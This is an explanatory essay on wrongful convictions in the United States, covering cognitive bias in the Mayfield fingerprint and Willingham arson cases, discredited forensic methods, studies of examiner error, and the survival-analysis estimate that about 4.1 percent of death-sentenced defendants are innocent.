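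Some evidence suggests that training can help investigators look for ways they might be wrong. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) found early improvements in reasoning after brief instructions of this kind, but do not yet know whether they lead to more accurate conclusions. Professionals may also be harder to change than novices. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues found that a method for comparing rival hypotheses reduced bias only among people without professional experience.

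A revised theory may be true even if nobody can test it, for instance because the police lost the samples. A detective can reasonably keep it in mind and look for other evidence. But a jury has to decide on the evidence it has, and if the prosecution can explain a DNA exclusion only by proposing another man whom nobody has identified or can test for, it has not removed the doubt.

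## The Brandon Mayfield fingerprint error: evidence that was not independent

In Norfolk, the laboratory results were correct and investigators changed their account of the crime to fit them. An account of the crime can also change what an expert finds. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) use the term "forensic confirmation bias" for the influence of case information or expectations on how an expert reads physical evidence. A court may then treat the expert's finding as independent support for a theory that helped to produce it. In the best-documented example, the FBI matched a fingerprint from a terrorist attack in Spain to an uninvolved lawyer in Oregon.

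### A fingerprint from Madrid

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed several commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes how the FBI laboratory handled one of these prints.

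Fingerprint examiners compare the points at which a skin ridge ends or splits in two. The FBI examiner Terry Green marked seven such points on the Madrid print, and a computer searched for similar patterns in a file of prints from people arrested in the United States. The search returned 20 candidates. Green compared them with the Madrid print by eye and decided on 19 March that it came from Brandon Mayfield, whose prints were on file from an arrest as a teenager. A second examiner, John Massey, verified the match, and the unit chief, Michael Wieners, agreed. Both knew Green's conclusion when they looked at the prints.

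The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. Agents learned that he was a Muslim, that his wife was an Egyptian immigrant and that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They found nothing linking him to the bombings. One federal prosecutor nevertheless called his religion a "mildly corroborating factor", although a very large number of innocent Americans were also Muslim.

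On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. The FBI laboratory replied two days later that it was "absolutely confident", without first finding out why the Spanish disagreed, and then sent an examiner to Madrid to explain the match. On 6 May agents arrested Mayfield as a material witness, someone a court may detain because it needs their testimony. The court appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, who agreed with the FBI on 19 May. The same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left jail the next day, after two weeks, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May. The government later apologised to him and paid him $2 million.

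### What similarity explains and what bias explains

Daoud's and Mayfield's fingerprints were similar. Other FBI examiners later identified Daoud using ten of the 15 points that Green had matched to Mayfield. The ten lay in similar positions on both men's fingers, with similar numbers of ridges between them, although some were ridge endings on one finger and splits on the other. The inspector general found no systematic study of how often such similarity occurs, but published examples of prints from different people had shown at most eight or nine such points in agreement.

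The computer search made such a coincidence much more likely. The FBI's databases held the prints of more than 47 million people, and the program picks out those that most resemble the print from the scene. If the person who left that print is not on file, as Daoud was not, the program returns the most similar prints from other people. Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints against certified examiners, told the inquiry that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications, all but one involving a candidate from a computer search.

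Similarity does not explain the other five points, because nothing on Daoud's finger corresponds to them. The Madrid print is blurred or ambiguous in those places, and Green had marked none of the five before he saw Mayfield's print. He also changed his reading of five of the seven points he had marked for the search, and each change made the reading agree better with Mayfield's print. His first reading was correct for four of those five. The inspector general called this circular reasoning, because Green used Mayfield's clear print to decide what the unclear one showed. This reasoning closely resembles the coherence shifts in the Quest experiments.

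The examiners did the same with details smaller than the points, such as pores and tiny dots between ridges, counting those that agreed with Mayfield and treating the rest as distortion. Wieners had found one pair of dots very persuasive. It appeared on one print of Mayfield's finger from his military service, but not on another taken the same day or on the one from his teenage arrest. None of these details matched Daoud.

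The examiners also had to explain why the whole upper left part of the Madrid print did not fit Mayfield. Under the FBI's rules, a single unexplained difference ruled out a match. They decided that this part came from a separate touch, perhaps by someone else, although the ridges continued consistently across the gap and the pressure looked the same on both sides. The inspector general found each of their explanations for the other differences plausible, but thought that together they required too many rationalisations for a laboratory that claimed 100 percent certainty.

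The examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they made the match, so it cannot have caused the original error. They knew it by the time the Spanish objected, and the inspector general believed that this contributed to their failure to re-examine the match. One examiner admitted that they might have been more sceptical if the print had seemed to belong to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from television advertisements. The match had led agents to investigate Mayfield's life, and what they found made it harder for the examiners to question the match.

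### Four experts and one opinion

Four experienced examiners identified Mayfield, but it is disputed how far the first influenced the later three. Soon after the error, the FBI convened an international panel of fingerprint specialists, and some members thought that knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" the verification. The inspector general found no compelling evidence of this, partly because Massey declined to be interviewed and had not been required to write down his reasons. The inspector general also gave weight to Moses's agreement, since he was an outsider and under no pressure to support an FBI colleague.

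That argument is only partly convincing. Moses had no colleague to please, but he knew what the FBI had concluded. By his later account, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" when he saw how many points agreed. An expert can give weight to a respected laboratory's opinion without feeling pressured. But the prints were similar enough that some of the four might have made the mistake even working alone, though nobody can now tell how many. The Spanish examiners, who had the same print and reached a different result, were the only real check, and the FBI treated their disagreement as something to correct.

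### How a confession reaches other evidence

A confession can influence other evidence more strongly than a colleague's opinion does, because it seems to settle who did it. Kukucka, in *Combating Confirmation Bias*, describes Barry Laughman, who confessed to raping and murdering an elderly neighbour. The rapist had type A blood and Laughman had type B. A chemist then proposed theories to explain the mismatch. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *False Confessions May Lead to More Errors in Evidence, a Study Shows*, the examiner testified that one blood type can turn into another as a sample breaks down, which is untrue. Two witnesses told the police they had seen the woman alive after the time Laughman said he killed her. The police sent them home, saying they "must have seen a ghost". DNA cleared Laughman after 16 years in prison.

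The witnesses in Laughman's case kept to what they had seen, but hearing about a confession may lead a witness to change an account. In a 2009 experiment, Lisa Hasel and Saul Kassin staged a theft in front of 206 students and then showed them a lineup that did not include the thief. Two days later, they told some of the students that a particular man in the lineup had confessed. Of the students told this, 61 percent of those who had picked someone else changed their identification, and half of those who had correctly picked nobody now picked the man said to have confessed.

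The students who changed their minds made an understandable choice, since most people would trust a confession over their own memory of a stranger's face. The error comes later, when a jury counts the confession and the identification as two separate pieces of evidence. In ASIS International's *Confessions Corrupting Witnesses* (2009), Hasel says that the two "really should just be considered one piece of evidence".

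A confession can also lead defence witnesses to withdraw an alibi. In *Lost Proof of Innocence* (2016), Stéphanie Marion, Jeff Kukucka and colleagues had participants spend a session with a woman secretly working with the researchers. The experimenter then said that money had disappeared from a nearby office during the session, and the participants confirmed that the woman had been with them. When they heard that she denied the theft, 95 percent maintained her alibi. When they heard that she had confessed, only 45 percent did, and the figure fell to 20 percent if the experimenter also hinted that supporting her might make them look like accomplices. If a witness withdrew an alibi this way in a real case, the jury would probably never learn that the innocent suspect once had one.

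A confession also affects how people read physical evidence. In 2014 Kukucka and Kassin asked laypeople to compare a robber's handwriting with a defendant's. The samples came from different people. Participants who read that the defendant had confessed and later retracted it were more likely to conclude that one person had written both. A second study found the same effect when people judged the samples before and after reading about the case. None of the participants were trained document examiners, so the experiments are better evidence of how the bias works than of how common it is in laboratories.

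Belief in a suspect's guilt sometimes keeps investigators from gathering evidence. The FBI laboratory could have given the Madrid print to a fresh examiner after the Spanish objection, but it did not. Police who have a confession may see no reason to test a second suspect's blood or look for camera footage of him. A test that was never run can't contradict the other evidence, so the case against the defendant looks more coherent than it would if the test had been done.

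To see whether confessions have this effect in real cases, Kassin, Daniel Bogart and Jacqueline Kerner (2012) went through the first 241 DNA exonerations in the Innocence Project's files. False confessions played a part in 59 of them. In 78 percent of the 59, the prosecution had also relied on at least one other kind of bad evidence:

- invalid or improper forensic science in 63 percent
- a mistaken eyewitness in 29 percent
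- an informant in 19 percent

Cases with a false confession were more likely to contain several kinds of error than cases with a mistaken eyewitness. In the false-confession cases with several kinds of error, the confession came first about two thirds of the time.

The order of events fits the idea that the confession corrupted what followed, but it doesn't prove it. Tunnel vision may lead detectives both to extract a confession and to recruit a lying informant. A rape victim's identification may also be enough for a prosecutor to go to trial, which would leave fewer opportunities for other errors in those cases. For a jury, though, the difference hardly matters, because the items of evidence are not independent whether the confession caused the other errors or the detectives' certainty caused them all.

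### Testing the examiners

Researchers used Mayfield's case to test experts without their knowledge. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2005) describes an experiment on five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience, who had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year. For each examiner, the researchers found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experts confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then handed each examiner the old pair, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for an opinion based on the prints alone.

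Only one examiner still called the pair a match. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and another said there was too little information to decide.

Five people is a very small sample. Dror and colleagues reply that if they had tested fifty examiners and only the same four had changed their minds, roughly one in ten would still have proved susceptible (4 in 50 is 8 percent). A better reply is to compare the result with how often examiners change their minds anyway. In a 2012 study for the FBI, Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 72 examiners some of the same pairs again after several months, and they repeated about 89 percent of their identifications. If each of the five examiners had an 11 percent chance of dropping a match anyway, the probability that at least four would do so is about 1 in 1,500. So chance is unlikely to explain the result, unless these prints were much harder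 than those in the FBI study.

A more serious limitation is that the examiners were told the pair was a famous mistake, an unusually strong hint that pushed them away from a match. An error in that direction helps a guilty suspect, whereas Mayfield's examiners wrongly declared a match. In slides on the website of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, the presenter answers the objections about sample size and the unusual hint with a second experiment by Dror and David Charlton. Six examiners each re-examined eight pairs from their own past cases, some with ordinary case information, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. They changed four of 24 decisions when the information contradicted them and two of 24 when they had no such information. This experiment is more realistic, but the difference is small enough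 to be chance.

In another experiment, in 2009, Glenn Langenburg, Christophe Champod and Pat Wertheim told some examiners what a well-known expert had supposedly concluded about the prints they were verifying. These examiners were more cautious than a group without that information, giving fewer definite answers and fewer wrong ones. But laypeople in a similar experiment tended to adopt the expert's supposed conclusion when it was wrong. Together, the experiments make it very likely that context can change an examiner's decision on a difficult print, but they provide much less evidence about how often it produces a false match.

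Even DNA results can depend on interpretation when a sample contains several people's DNA. In 2011 Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 analysts a DNA mixture from a Georgia gang rape without telling them anything about the case. The original analysts knew that one of the attackers had named Kerry Robinson as an accomplice, and they concluded that Robinson could not be excluded as a contributor. Only one of the 17 agreed, while twelve excluded him and four found the sample inconclusive. Different laboratory rules may account for some of the disagreement, but the accusation may also have influenced the original analysts. The jury had seen the accusation and the DNA result as two separate reasons to convict. Robinson went free in 2020.

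### How accurate fingerprint comparison is

Before the Mayfield case, fingerprint examiners made very strong claims about their accuracy. An FBI unit chief testified in 2002 that the bureau made a wrong identification about once every 11 years, and some examiners maintained that the method itself, properly applied, had an error rate of zero. The FBI figure could include only errors that someone had discovered, and the Mayfield error came to light only because the Spanish police kept looking.

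Later studies measured accuracy with prints whose source the researchers knew. In the largest early study, published by Ulery and colleagues in 2011, each of 169 examiners judged about 100 pairs of prints. They wrongly matched 0.1 percent of the pairs from different people and wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of the pairs from the same person. No two examiners made the same false match, which suggests that a second examiner who does not know the first result would catch most false matches.

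In 2016, a presidential advisory council found that fingerprint comparison is a valid method, but that its false-match rate could be much higher than jurors expect. Allowing for uncertainty, the council put the rate at up to 1 in 306 based on the FBI study and up to 1 in 18 based on a Florida study, though many of the errors in the Florida study may have been clerical.

Neither study focused on the problem in Mayfield's case, a close non-match from a huge database. Austin Hicklin and colleagues published a study in 2025 that did. In it, 156 examiners compared prints from searches of the FBI's current system. They wrongly matched about 0.2 percent of the pairs from different people, and one examiner made most of those errors. They correctly matched about 63 percent of the pairs from the same person. The low rate of wrong matches is reassuring, given that the databases have become much larger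 and better at finding similar prints since 2004.

These figures give a match a likelihood ratio of around 300, which is strong evidence but well short of certainty. If the odds that a suspect left a print are even before the comparison, a match raises them to 300 to 1. But the person who handled a bag of detonators in Spain was unlikely to be in an American arrest file. If the odds started at 1 to 100, a match would raise them only to 3 to 1.

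The low error rates also don't show that examiners resist bias. The participants in these studies received prints without a suspect's name, a confession or a colleague's conclusion, and they knew that researchers were testing them. An examiner who makes very few false matches under those conditions might make more after a detective mentions that the suspect confessed.

### Which information an expert needs

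Many forensic experts object that they can't work without context. A fingerprint examiner may need to know what surface a print was on, because a curved bottle distorts it differently from a sheet of glass. The objection is strongest in forensic pathology, where the circumstances of a death are part of what the doctor has to explain. In a 2021 experiment, Dror and colleagues gave pathologists the same medical findings about a dead child. The pathologists were more likely to call the death a homicide if the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Critics replied that who was looking after a child is relevant to how the child died, and that the experiment changed race and carer together, so nobody could tell which had affected the pathologists' decisions.

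The critics have a point about the carer. But a pathologist who uses such information should say so, because the jury will also hear about the boyfriend. The same is true of a fingerprint examiner who knows about a confession. If most people who confess are guilty, an examiner who takes the confession into account might be right more often, but jurors who hear both the confession and the examiner's conclusion would count the confession twice. Some laboratories now withhold such information from examiners until they have recorded a conclusion.

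## Cameron Todd Willingham: convictions built on discredited forensic methods

Arson investigators in the early 1990s relied on signs that nobody had properly tested, and several of those signs turned out to be common in accidental fires. These signs helped convict Cameron Todd Willingham, whom Texas executed for a fire that may not have been a crime. The problem was more basic than in fingerprint comparison, a valid method that bias can spoil in a particular case.

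### The fire in Corsicana

On 23 December 1991, a fire burned through the house in Corsicana where Willingham, aged 23, lived with his wife and three daughters. His wife was out. Two-year-old Amber and the one-year-old twins, Karmon and Kameron, died. Willingham said that Amber's cries had woken him, that he had searched for the girls in thick smoke, and that he had run outside when he couldn't find them.

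Douglas Fogg, the local assistant fire chief, and Manuel Vasquez, a deputy state fire marshal, examined the ruins and concluded that someone had poured liquid fuel in the children's bedroom, along the hall and out through the front door. Willingham refused to plead guilty in return for a life sentence. In August 1992 a jury took about an hour to convict him of murder, and Texas executed him on 17 February 2004.

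### What the burn patterns meant

Investigators had long reasoned that fire burns upward, so deep burns on a floor meant someone had put fuel there. Flashover, when a whole room ignites, undermines this reasoning. Hot gases from a burning sofa or bed collect under the ceiling. When they reach roughly 600°C, they radiate enough heat to ignite almost everything exposed in the room, including the floor covering. From then on, the fire burns most fiercely where air comes in, which may be far from where it started.

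| Sign in the Willingham house | How Vasquez read it | What fire research showed |
|---|---|---|
| Puddle-shaped charring on the floor | Someone poured a liquid fuel | Flashover chars floors in irregular shapes without any liquid |
| Severe burning at the door's aluminium threshold | A wood fire is not hot enough, so a liquid fuel was present | Wood and petrol fires reach similar temperatures, and air from a doorway feeds the flames |
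| Finely cracked ("crazed") window glass | A liquid fuel heated the glass very fast | Cold water from fire hoses crazes hot glass |
| Several apparent starting points | Someone lit several fires | After flashover, one fire can leave separate areas of heavy burning |
| Brown stains on the concrete porch | A liquid fuel had burned there | Rust and debris mixed with hose water commonly leave such stains |

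The fire scientist John Lentini and his colleagues tested the belief about glass. They inspected 50 houses burnt in a 1991 wildfire in Oakland, California, and found crazed glass in 12. In the laboratory, rapid heating did not craze glass, but spraying hot glass with water did.

Chemical tests found a possible fuel in only one sample from the Willingham house, taken near the front door. The family kept a charcoal grill on the porch, so spilled lighter fluid could explain it.

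Suppose puddle-shaped charring appears in 90 percent of both arson and accidental fires once a room has passed flashover. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and twenty such signs together still have a ratio of 1. Vasquez listed about twenty signs of arson. An investigator who wrongly thought each was three times as common in arson as in accidental fires, and treated them as independent, would multiply twenty 3s together and get a combined likelihood ratio of about 3.5 billion to 1.

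Vasquez testified that he had investigated 1,200 to 1,500 fires and that nearly all of them were arson. According to David Grann's 2009 *New Yorker* article "Trial by Fire", the fire marshal's office normally found arson in about half its cases. This kind of experience doesn't correct mistakes, because an investigator who calls an accident arson and then sees a jury convict will think he was right.

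### Tests with a known answer

In October 1990 a fire on Lime Street in Jacksonville, Florida, killed six people. Gerald Lewis, who escaped, said it had started on a couch, but investigators saw signs of poured fuel in the hallway. Prosecutors asked Lentini and another fire scientist, John DeHaan, to help with the case. An almost identical house stood nearby, awaiting demolition, so the two scientists furnished it to match and set fire to a couch without liquid fuel.

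The room reached flashover in about four and a half minutes. Many investigators would have expected a fire without added fuel to take much longer and treated such speed as another sign of arson. The test also left burns in the hallway like those that had incriminated Lewis. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and Lentini, who had been ready to testify against Lewis, later said he had almost sent a man to die.

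One fire can show that an accident may leave these marks, but it can't show how often investigators misread them. In 2005 the fire investigator Steven Carman and his colleagues burned two furnished rooms in Las Vegas for about two minutes after flashover, then asked 53 investigators which quarter of each room the fire had started in. Three were right about the first room and three about the second, while guessing would have given about 13 correct answers per room. They did worse than chance because they mostly picked the most heavily burned area, which was where air had come in.

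In a similar exercise in Oklahoma in 2007, about 84 percent of investigators found the right quarter of a room that had burned for 30 seconds after flashover, but only 25 percent did when the room had burned for three minutes. Burn patterns are therefore informative after short fires but can be worthless after long ones. An investigator who misplaces the origin will also look for the cause in the wrong place and, finding no faulty heater there, may conclude that someone set the fire.

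### How the signs became a story

Vasquez's interpretation of the burn patterns on the floor gave the prosecution a culprit and an intent as well as a cause. If someone had poured fuel, the fire was deliberate, and only Willingham could have set it. Fuel under the beds and across the way out would mean that he had meant to trap the children. Vasquez told the jurors that the intent was to kill the girls, and also that "the fire does not lie". For a motive, prosecutors suggested that the children had got in the way of Willingham's drinking and dart-playing. This was a weak reason for a triple murder, but the physical evidence seemed to have established that he did it.

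Johnny Webb, a jail inmate, testified that Willingham had confessed to him. Webb said Willingham set the fire to hide an injury his wife had inflicted on one of the girls. The autopsies found no such injury, and the story did not match the motive the prosecution alleged. Webb later withdrew his testimony, then stood by it again. In 2014 he told the journalist Maurice Possley that he had lied in return for help from the prosecutor, John Jackson. Jackson denied any deal, and a jury cleared him of professional misconduct in 2017.

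Most of the character evidence came at sentencing, after the verdict. Willingham had beaten his wife, even while she was pregnant, and jurors could reasonably consider that. But one witness linked his heavy-metal posters to an interest in violence and death, and the psychiatrist James Grigson, who had never examined him, called him a severe sociopath.

Grann found that some witnesses changed their accounts once they knew about the arson finding. A neighbour first described Willingham screaming that his babies were inside, and later stressed that he had moved his car away from the flames. A chaplain first said that people had to restrain Willingham from going back in, and later said that he had seemed in complete control. These changes resemble the coherence shifts in the Quest experiments. The jury heard the neighbours' doubts as support for the fire evidence, although the fire evidence may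 have caused those doubts.

### What the commission found, and who still thinks he was guilty

Days before the execution, the fire scientist Gerald Hurst reviewed the evidence and found no valid sign of arson. Willingham's lawyer sent his report to the state's pardons board and to Governor Rick Perry, but neither stopped the execution. Later that year, Texas freed Ernest Willis, another man on death row for a fatal fire. According to the Innocence Project's *Background* page on the state's later inquiry, the forensic analysis in the two cases was identical.

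The Texas Forensic Science Commission, a state body that investigates complaints about forensic work, then took up both cases. Its outside expert, Craig Beyler, reported in 2009 that Vasquez's findings had no scientific basis and compared his approach to that of "mystics or psychics". Two days before Beyler was due to present his report, Perry replaced three commission members, including the chairman, which delayed the inquiry.

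The commission's draft report, *In the matter of Cameron Todd Willingham* (2010), expressly did not address whether Willingham was guilty. The commission had no power to exonerate him or reopen his case (Insurance Journal, *Texas Science Panel Adopts Arson Recommendations*, 2011). But in April 2011 it acknowledged that discredited arson indicators had played a part in the conviction (*Forensic panel urges new look at old arson cases*, 2011). It completed its work that October with 17 recommendations. A new review of more than 700 old cases was expected to follow (New England Innocence Project, *Texas to Re-examine Old Arson Cases*). The state fire marshal's office, which had stood by Vasquez's conclusions in 2010, agreed to take part.

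Perry and Jackson have continued to defend the conviction, and Perry called Willingham a monster. Willingham's own trial lawyer also thinks he was guilty. Jackson has pointed to a refrigerator that blocked the back door, but Fogg, who believed the fire was arson, told Grann that the refrigerator had nothing to do with the fire. Willingham's former wife once believed he was innocent. She later said he had confessed to her shortly before he died, though she had said otherwise in between.

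Experts cited in the Death Penalty Information Center's *INNOCENCE* (2025) say investigators should have classed the cause of the fire as "undetermined". That does not prove the fire was an accident, and no court has cleared Willingham. But the rest of the case against him mostly concerned his character and what two people said he had told them, and neither can easily replace evidence that a crime took place.

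### Testing whether a method works

A forensic method is scientifically valid if it gives correct answers often enough, under known conditions, to be useful. Researchers can measure this directly, as they did for fingerprints. Agreement among examiners does not show that a method is valid, because examiners can agree on a wrong answer, as most of the investigators in Las Vegas would have done about where to look.

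In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the forensic disciplines used in American courts. It concluded that, apart from nuclear DNA analysis, no method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with high certainty. It also found that arson investigators still used many rules of thumb that research had disproved. The committee called for research on error rates and bias, mandatory accreditation of laboratories, and a national institute for forensic science independent of the police, which Congress never created.

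The presidential council that assessed fingerprint comparison in 2016 set a more exact test for methods that depend on an examiner's judgment. It wanted several studies by independent groups, using realistic samples with known answers, before any expert testified to a match. Examiners would then have to tell the court the error rate. The Justice Department declined to adopt these recommendations, and the National District Attorneys Association objected that the council had ignored a large body of other research. That research may be useful for understanding how hair grows or how skin bruises, but it can't show how often examiners are wrong, which a jury needs to know to decide how much weight to give a match.

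### Hair and bite marks

Before DNA testing, examiners compared hairs under a microscope for colour, thickness and internal structure. In 2015 the FBI and two defence organisations reported on 268 trials in which testimony about these comparisons had helped the prosecution. FBI examiners had made scientifically unsupported statements in 257 of them, or 96 percent, for example by implying that a hair could have come only from the defendant. Courts had sentenced the defendants to death in 33 of these 257 cases. The 96 percent figure is the share of trials with overstated testimony, so it doesn't show how many of the hairs came from someone else or how many defendants were innocent.

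An earlier FBI study had compared microscopic results with DNA tests on the same hairs. Examiners had associated 80 hairs with a particular person, and DNA ruled out nine of those associations, or 11 percent. The presidential council pointed out that the false-match rate should be calculated from the 26 hairs that DNA showed had come from someone other than the person they were compared with. Examiners had associated nine of those 26, or 35 percent. Even if examiners never missed a true match, they would be only about three times as likely to associate a hair with the person it came from as with someone else.

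Bite-mark analysis has even less support. Ray Krone spent a decade in prison in Arizona, part of it on death row, after a dental expert matched his crooked teeth to marks on a murdered woman. In 2002 DNA identified another man. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American government's measurement agency, concluded in 2023 that the field lacked a sufficient scientific foundation. Its reviewers found no good evidence that the biting edges of people's front teeth are unique, that skin records them accurately, or that examiners can reliably interpret the marks. In a 2015 study, 39 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and judged whether each provided enough evidence to decide if the injury was a human bite. They agreed unanimously on only four.

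### Shaken babies and Robert Roberson

Researchers have largely settled the argument about bite marks, but doctors still disagree about shaken baby syndrome. The diagnosis traditionally relied on three findings: bleeding around the brain, bleeding in the retinas, and brain swelling or damage. From the 1970s, many doctors took these to mean that someone had shaken the child violently, often just before the collapse. That timing implied that whoever was with the child when they collapsed had done it.

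The American Academy of Pediatrics now prefers the term "abusive head trauma" and maintains the diagnosis is sound. It says doctors consider the whole history and rule out other causes rather than relying on the three findings alone. Critics reply that accidents and illness can produce the same findings, and that shaking without an impact may not generate enough force to cause them. In 2016 a Swedish government agency that assesses medical evidence found too little good research to say how accurately the three findings identify shaking.

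Researchers can't experiment by shaking babies, so many studies take confessions, court verdicts or a hospital team's opinion as proof of abuse. If the team based its opinion partly on the three findings, those findings will appear to predict abuse very well in the study. Confessions are somewhat better proof, but a parent may confess because a detective said that the medical evidence left no other explanation.

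Robert Roberson's two-year-old daughter Nikki died in Palestine, Texas, in 2002. He said she had fallen out of bed. A jury convicted him of murder in 2003 and sentenced him to death. The Innocence Project says the case depended entirely on shaken baby syndrome. But Jamie Landers (2026), in *Judge Grants State's Extension in Controversial "Shaken Baby" Innocence Case*, reports that the prosecution relied on the three findings "in part". The difference may decide his case, since the state's lawyers say there was plenty of other evidence to convict him, according to Davis Vanguard's *New Scientific Evidence Could Reopen Robert Roberson Death Penalty Case in Texas* (2026).

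Roberson's lawyers attribute the death to undiagnosed pneumonia and dangerous medication. They attribute his flat manner at the hospital, which staff and police found suspicious, to autism, which doctors later diagnosed. Brian Wharton, who led the police investigation, now believes that Roberson is innocent, but Attorney General Ken Paxton still insisted that Roberson was guilty when The Texas Tribune (2024) covered the dispute.

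Texas lawmakers stopped Roberson's execution, planned for 17 October 2024, by summoning him to testify. A year later, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals halted another planned execution a week before its date and sent the case back to a trial court. TCADP's *Seeking Justice for Robert Roberson* (2026), a chronology by opponents of the death penalty, explains that the trial court must consider the appeals court's 2024 ruling for Andrew Roark. The appeals court overturned Roark's conviction because it found that the shaken baby evidence had been discredited.

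In April 2026, the judge asked both sides for written arguments on how the Roark ruling applies. Roberson's lawyers filed theirs on 12 June and asked for a one-day hearing. Four days later, KTBB's *New development for death row inmate* reported that the state had missed its deadline and asked for more time. The trial judge can only recommend an outcome, so even a recommendation for a new trial would return the case to the Court of Criminal Appeals.

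### How often bad forensic evidence appears among exonerations

The National Registry of Exonerations found false or misleading forensic evidence in 42 of the 147 exonerations in its 2024 report, or 29 percent. For 2025 it counted 39 of 97, or 40 percent, according to the extracts that Harold Levy reproduces. The newer report also revises the 2024 figure to 44 of 158, after the Registry learned of 11 more cases. (It still gives this as 29 percent, though 44 of 158 is nearer 28.)

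The share of cases with forensic errors rose from 2024 to 2025, even though their number fell from 44 to 39, because cases without forensic errors fell much further, from 114 to 58. The 2024 total included 17 drug cases tied to one Houston police officer, and clusters like that can change the percentage without any change in forensic science. The 2025 total will also grow as the Registry discovers more cases.

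The category covers more than discredited methods. Subramanyam Vedam spent over forty years in prison in Pennsylvania for a friend's murder. He was exonerated in 2025 after mistakes were found in the bullet-wound analysis, along with evidence that undermined a key witness. Patience Frazier of Nevada pleaded guilty to manslaughter after prosecutors blamed her for ending a pregnancy with drugs. Later testimony indicated that nobody could tell whether the baby was born alive. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury assessed the medical evidence against her.

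## The 4.1 percent estimate: how often courts convict innocent people

In 2006 Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of criminal convictions in the United States at 0.027 percent. Other estimates exceed 10 percent. In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) explain that Scalia's number is so low because it was calculated by dividing the exonerations known at the time, nearly all of them in murder and rape cases, by all felony convictions, including those for car theft, drug possession and tax evasion.

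Dividing exonerations by convictions would give the error rate only if every wrongful conviction were discovered. Suppose courts convict 10,000 people of murder and 10,000 of theft, and 300 in each group are innocent, an error rate of 3 percent. If lawyers eventually clear half of the innocent people convicted of murder but only one in a hundred of those convicted of theft, the exoneration rates are 1.5 percent for murder and 0.03 percent for theft. The rates differ fiftyfold only because lawyers cleared a larger share of the innocent people convicted of murder.

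Whether a wrongful conviction is discovered depends on the sentence as well as on surviving evidence. A convicted thief usually has no lawyer after the case ends and may leave prison before anyone could reopen it. Death sentences accounted for less than a tenth of 1 percent of American prison sentences, but about 12 percent of the exonerations from 1989 to early 2012. Gross and colleagues reasoned that if the search for errors on death row is thorough enough to find a large share of them, the exonerations there can set a minimum for the true error rate.

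### Leaving death row

Gross and colleagues followed all 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death from January 1973 to December 2004.

| Status at the end of 2004 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still on death row | 3,449 | 46.1% |
| Off death row but still in prison | 2,675 | 35.8% |
| Executed | 943 | 12.6% |
| Died of other causes on death row | 298 | 4.0% |
| Exonerated | 117 | 1.6% |

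The 1.6 percent is too low as an error rate, partly because many of these people had been on death row for only a year or two, while an exoneration took ten years on average. Also, more than a third had left death row but stayed in prison, usually because a court had reduced the sentence to life imprisonment. A prisoner facing execution nearly always has a lawyer, and judges and governors take special care not to let an innocent person die. Most of that attention ends when the sentence becomes life imprisonment. Of the 117 exonerations, 107 came from proceedings that began while the prisoner was on death row. Prisoners who no longer faced execution were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those who still did.

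### How the survival analysis works

The researchers wanted to know how many people would eventually be exonerated if everyone on death row stayed there. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study before it ends. Here exoneration replaces a patient's death, and leaving death row in any other way counts as dropping out. Their method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, calculates the chance of exoneration in each period among those still on death row, then combines these chances across periods.

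For example, suppose courts sentence 1,000 people to death. In the first ten years they exonerate 20, or 2 percent, and at the end of that time they move 480 others to life imprisonment. That leaves 500 on death row. In the next ten years they exonerate 10 of the 500, again 2 percent. A simple count gives 30 exonerations among 1,000 people, or 3 percent. The estimator gives

1 − (0.98 × 0.98) = 0.0396, or about 4 percent

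The difference is about ten of the 480 people, whom the courts would have exonerated if they had stayed on death row. The real calculation uses the exact time of each exoneration instead of ten-year blocks. It reached 4.1 percent at 21.4 years after conviction, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2 percent, which covers chance variation but not mistaken assumptions.

### Whether 4.1 percent is too low

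The main assumption is that people who leave death row would have had the same chance of exoneration, if they had stayed, as those who do stay. In the example, if the 480 would have had twice that chance, the total would be 4.9 percent. If none of them would have been exonerated, it would be 3 percent.

Gross and colleagues think the real estimate is too low, because a judge who doubts a prisoner's guilt may reduce the sentence instead of freeing him. They expect executed prisoners to include fewer innocent people than the rest, which would make the estimate too high, but nearly three times as many prisoners left for life imprisonment as for execution. They also calculated that a prisoner had a 2.2 percent chance of exoneration within 21.4 years if execution or a reduced sentence ended all hope of it, and a 48.3 percent chance of leaving with a reduced sentence. Suppose no executed prisoner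 would have won exoneration, but those with reduced sentences would have done so at 1.77 times the average rate. The result is then

2.2% + 1.77 × 2.2% × 48.3% = 4.1%

Nobody has measured the 1.77 figure, and the evidence that judges remove doubtful cases from death row is mostly anecdotal. The exoneration rate after removal may also be low partly because prisoners with the best proof of innocence go free directly from death row, leaving fewer people who could ever prove it among those moved to life imprisonment. Losing their lawyers must explain some of the drop, but it's hard to say how much.

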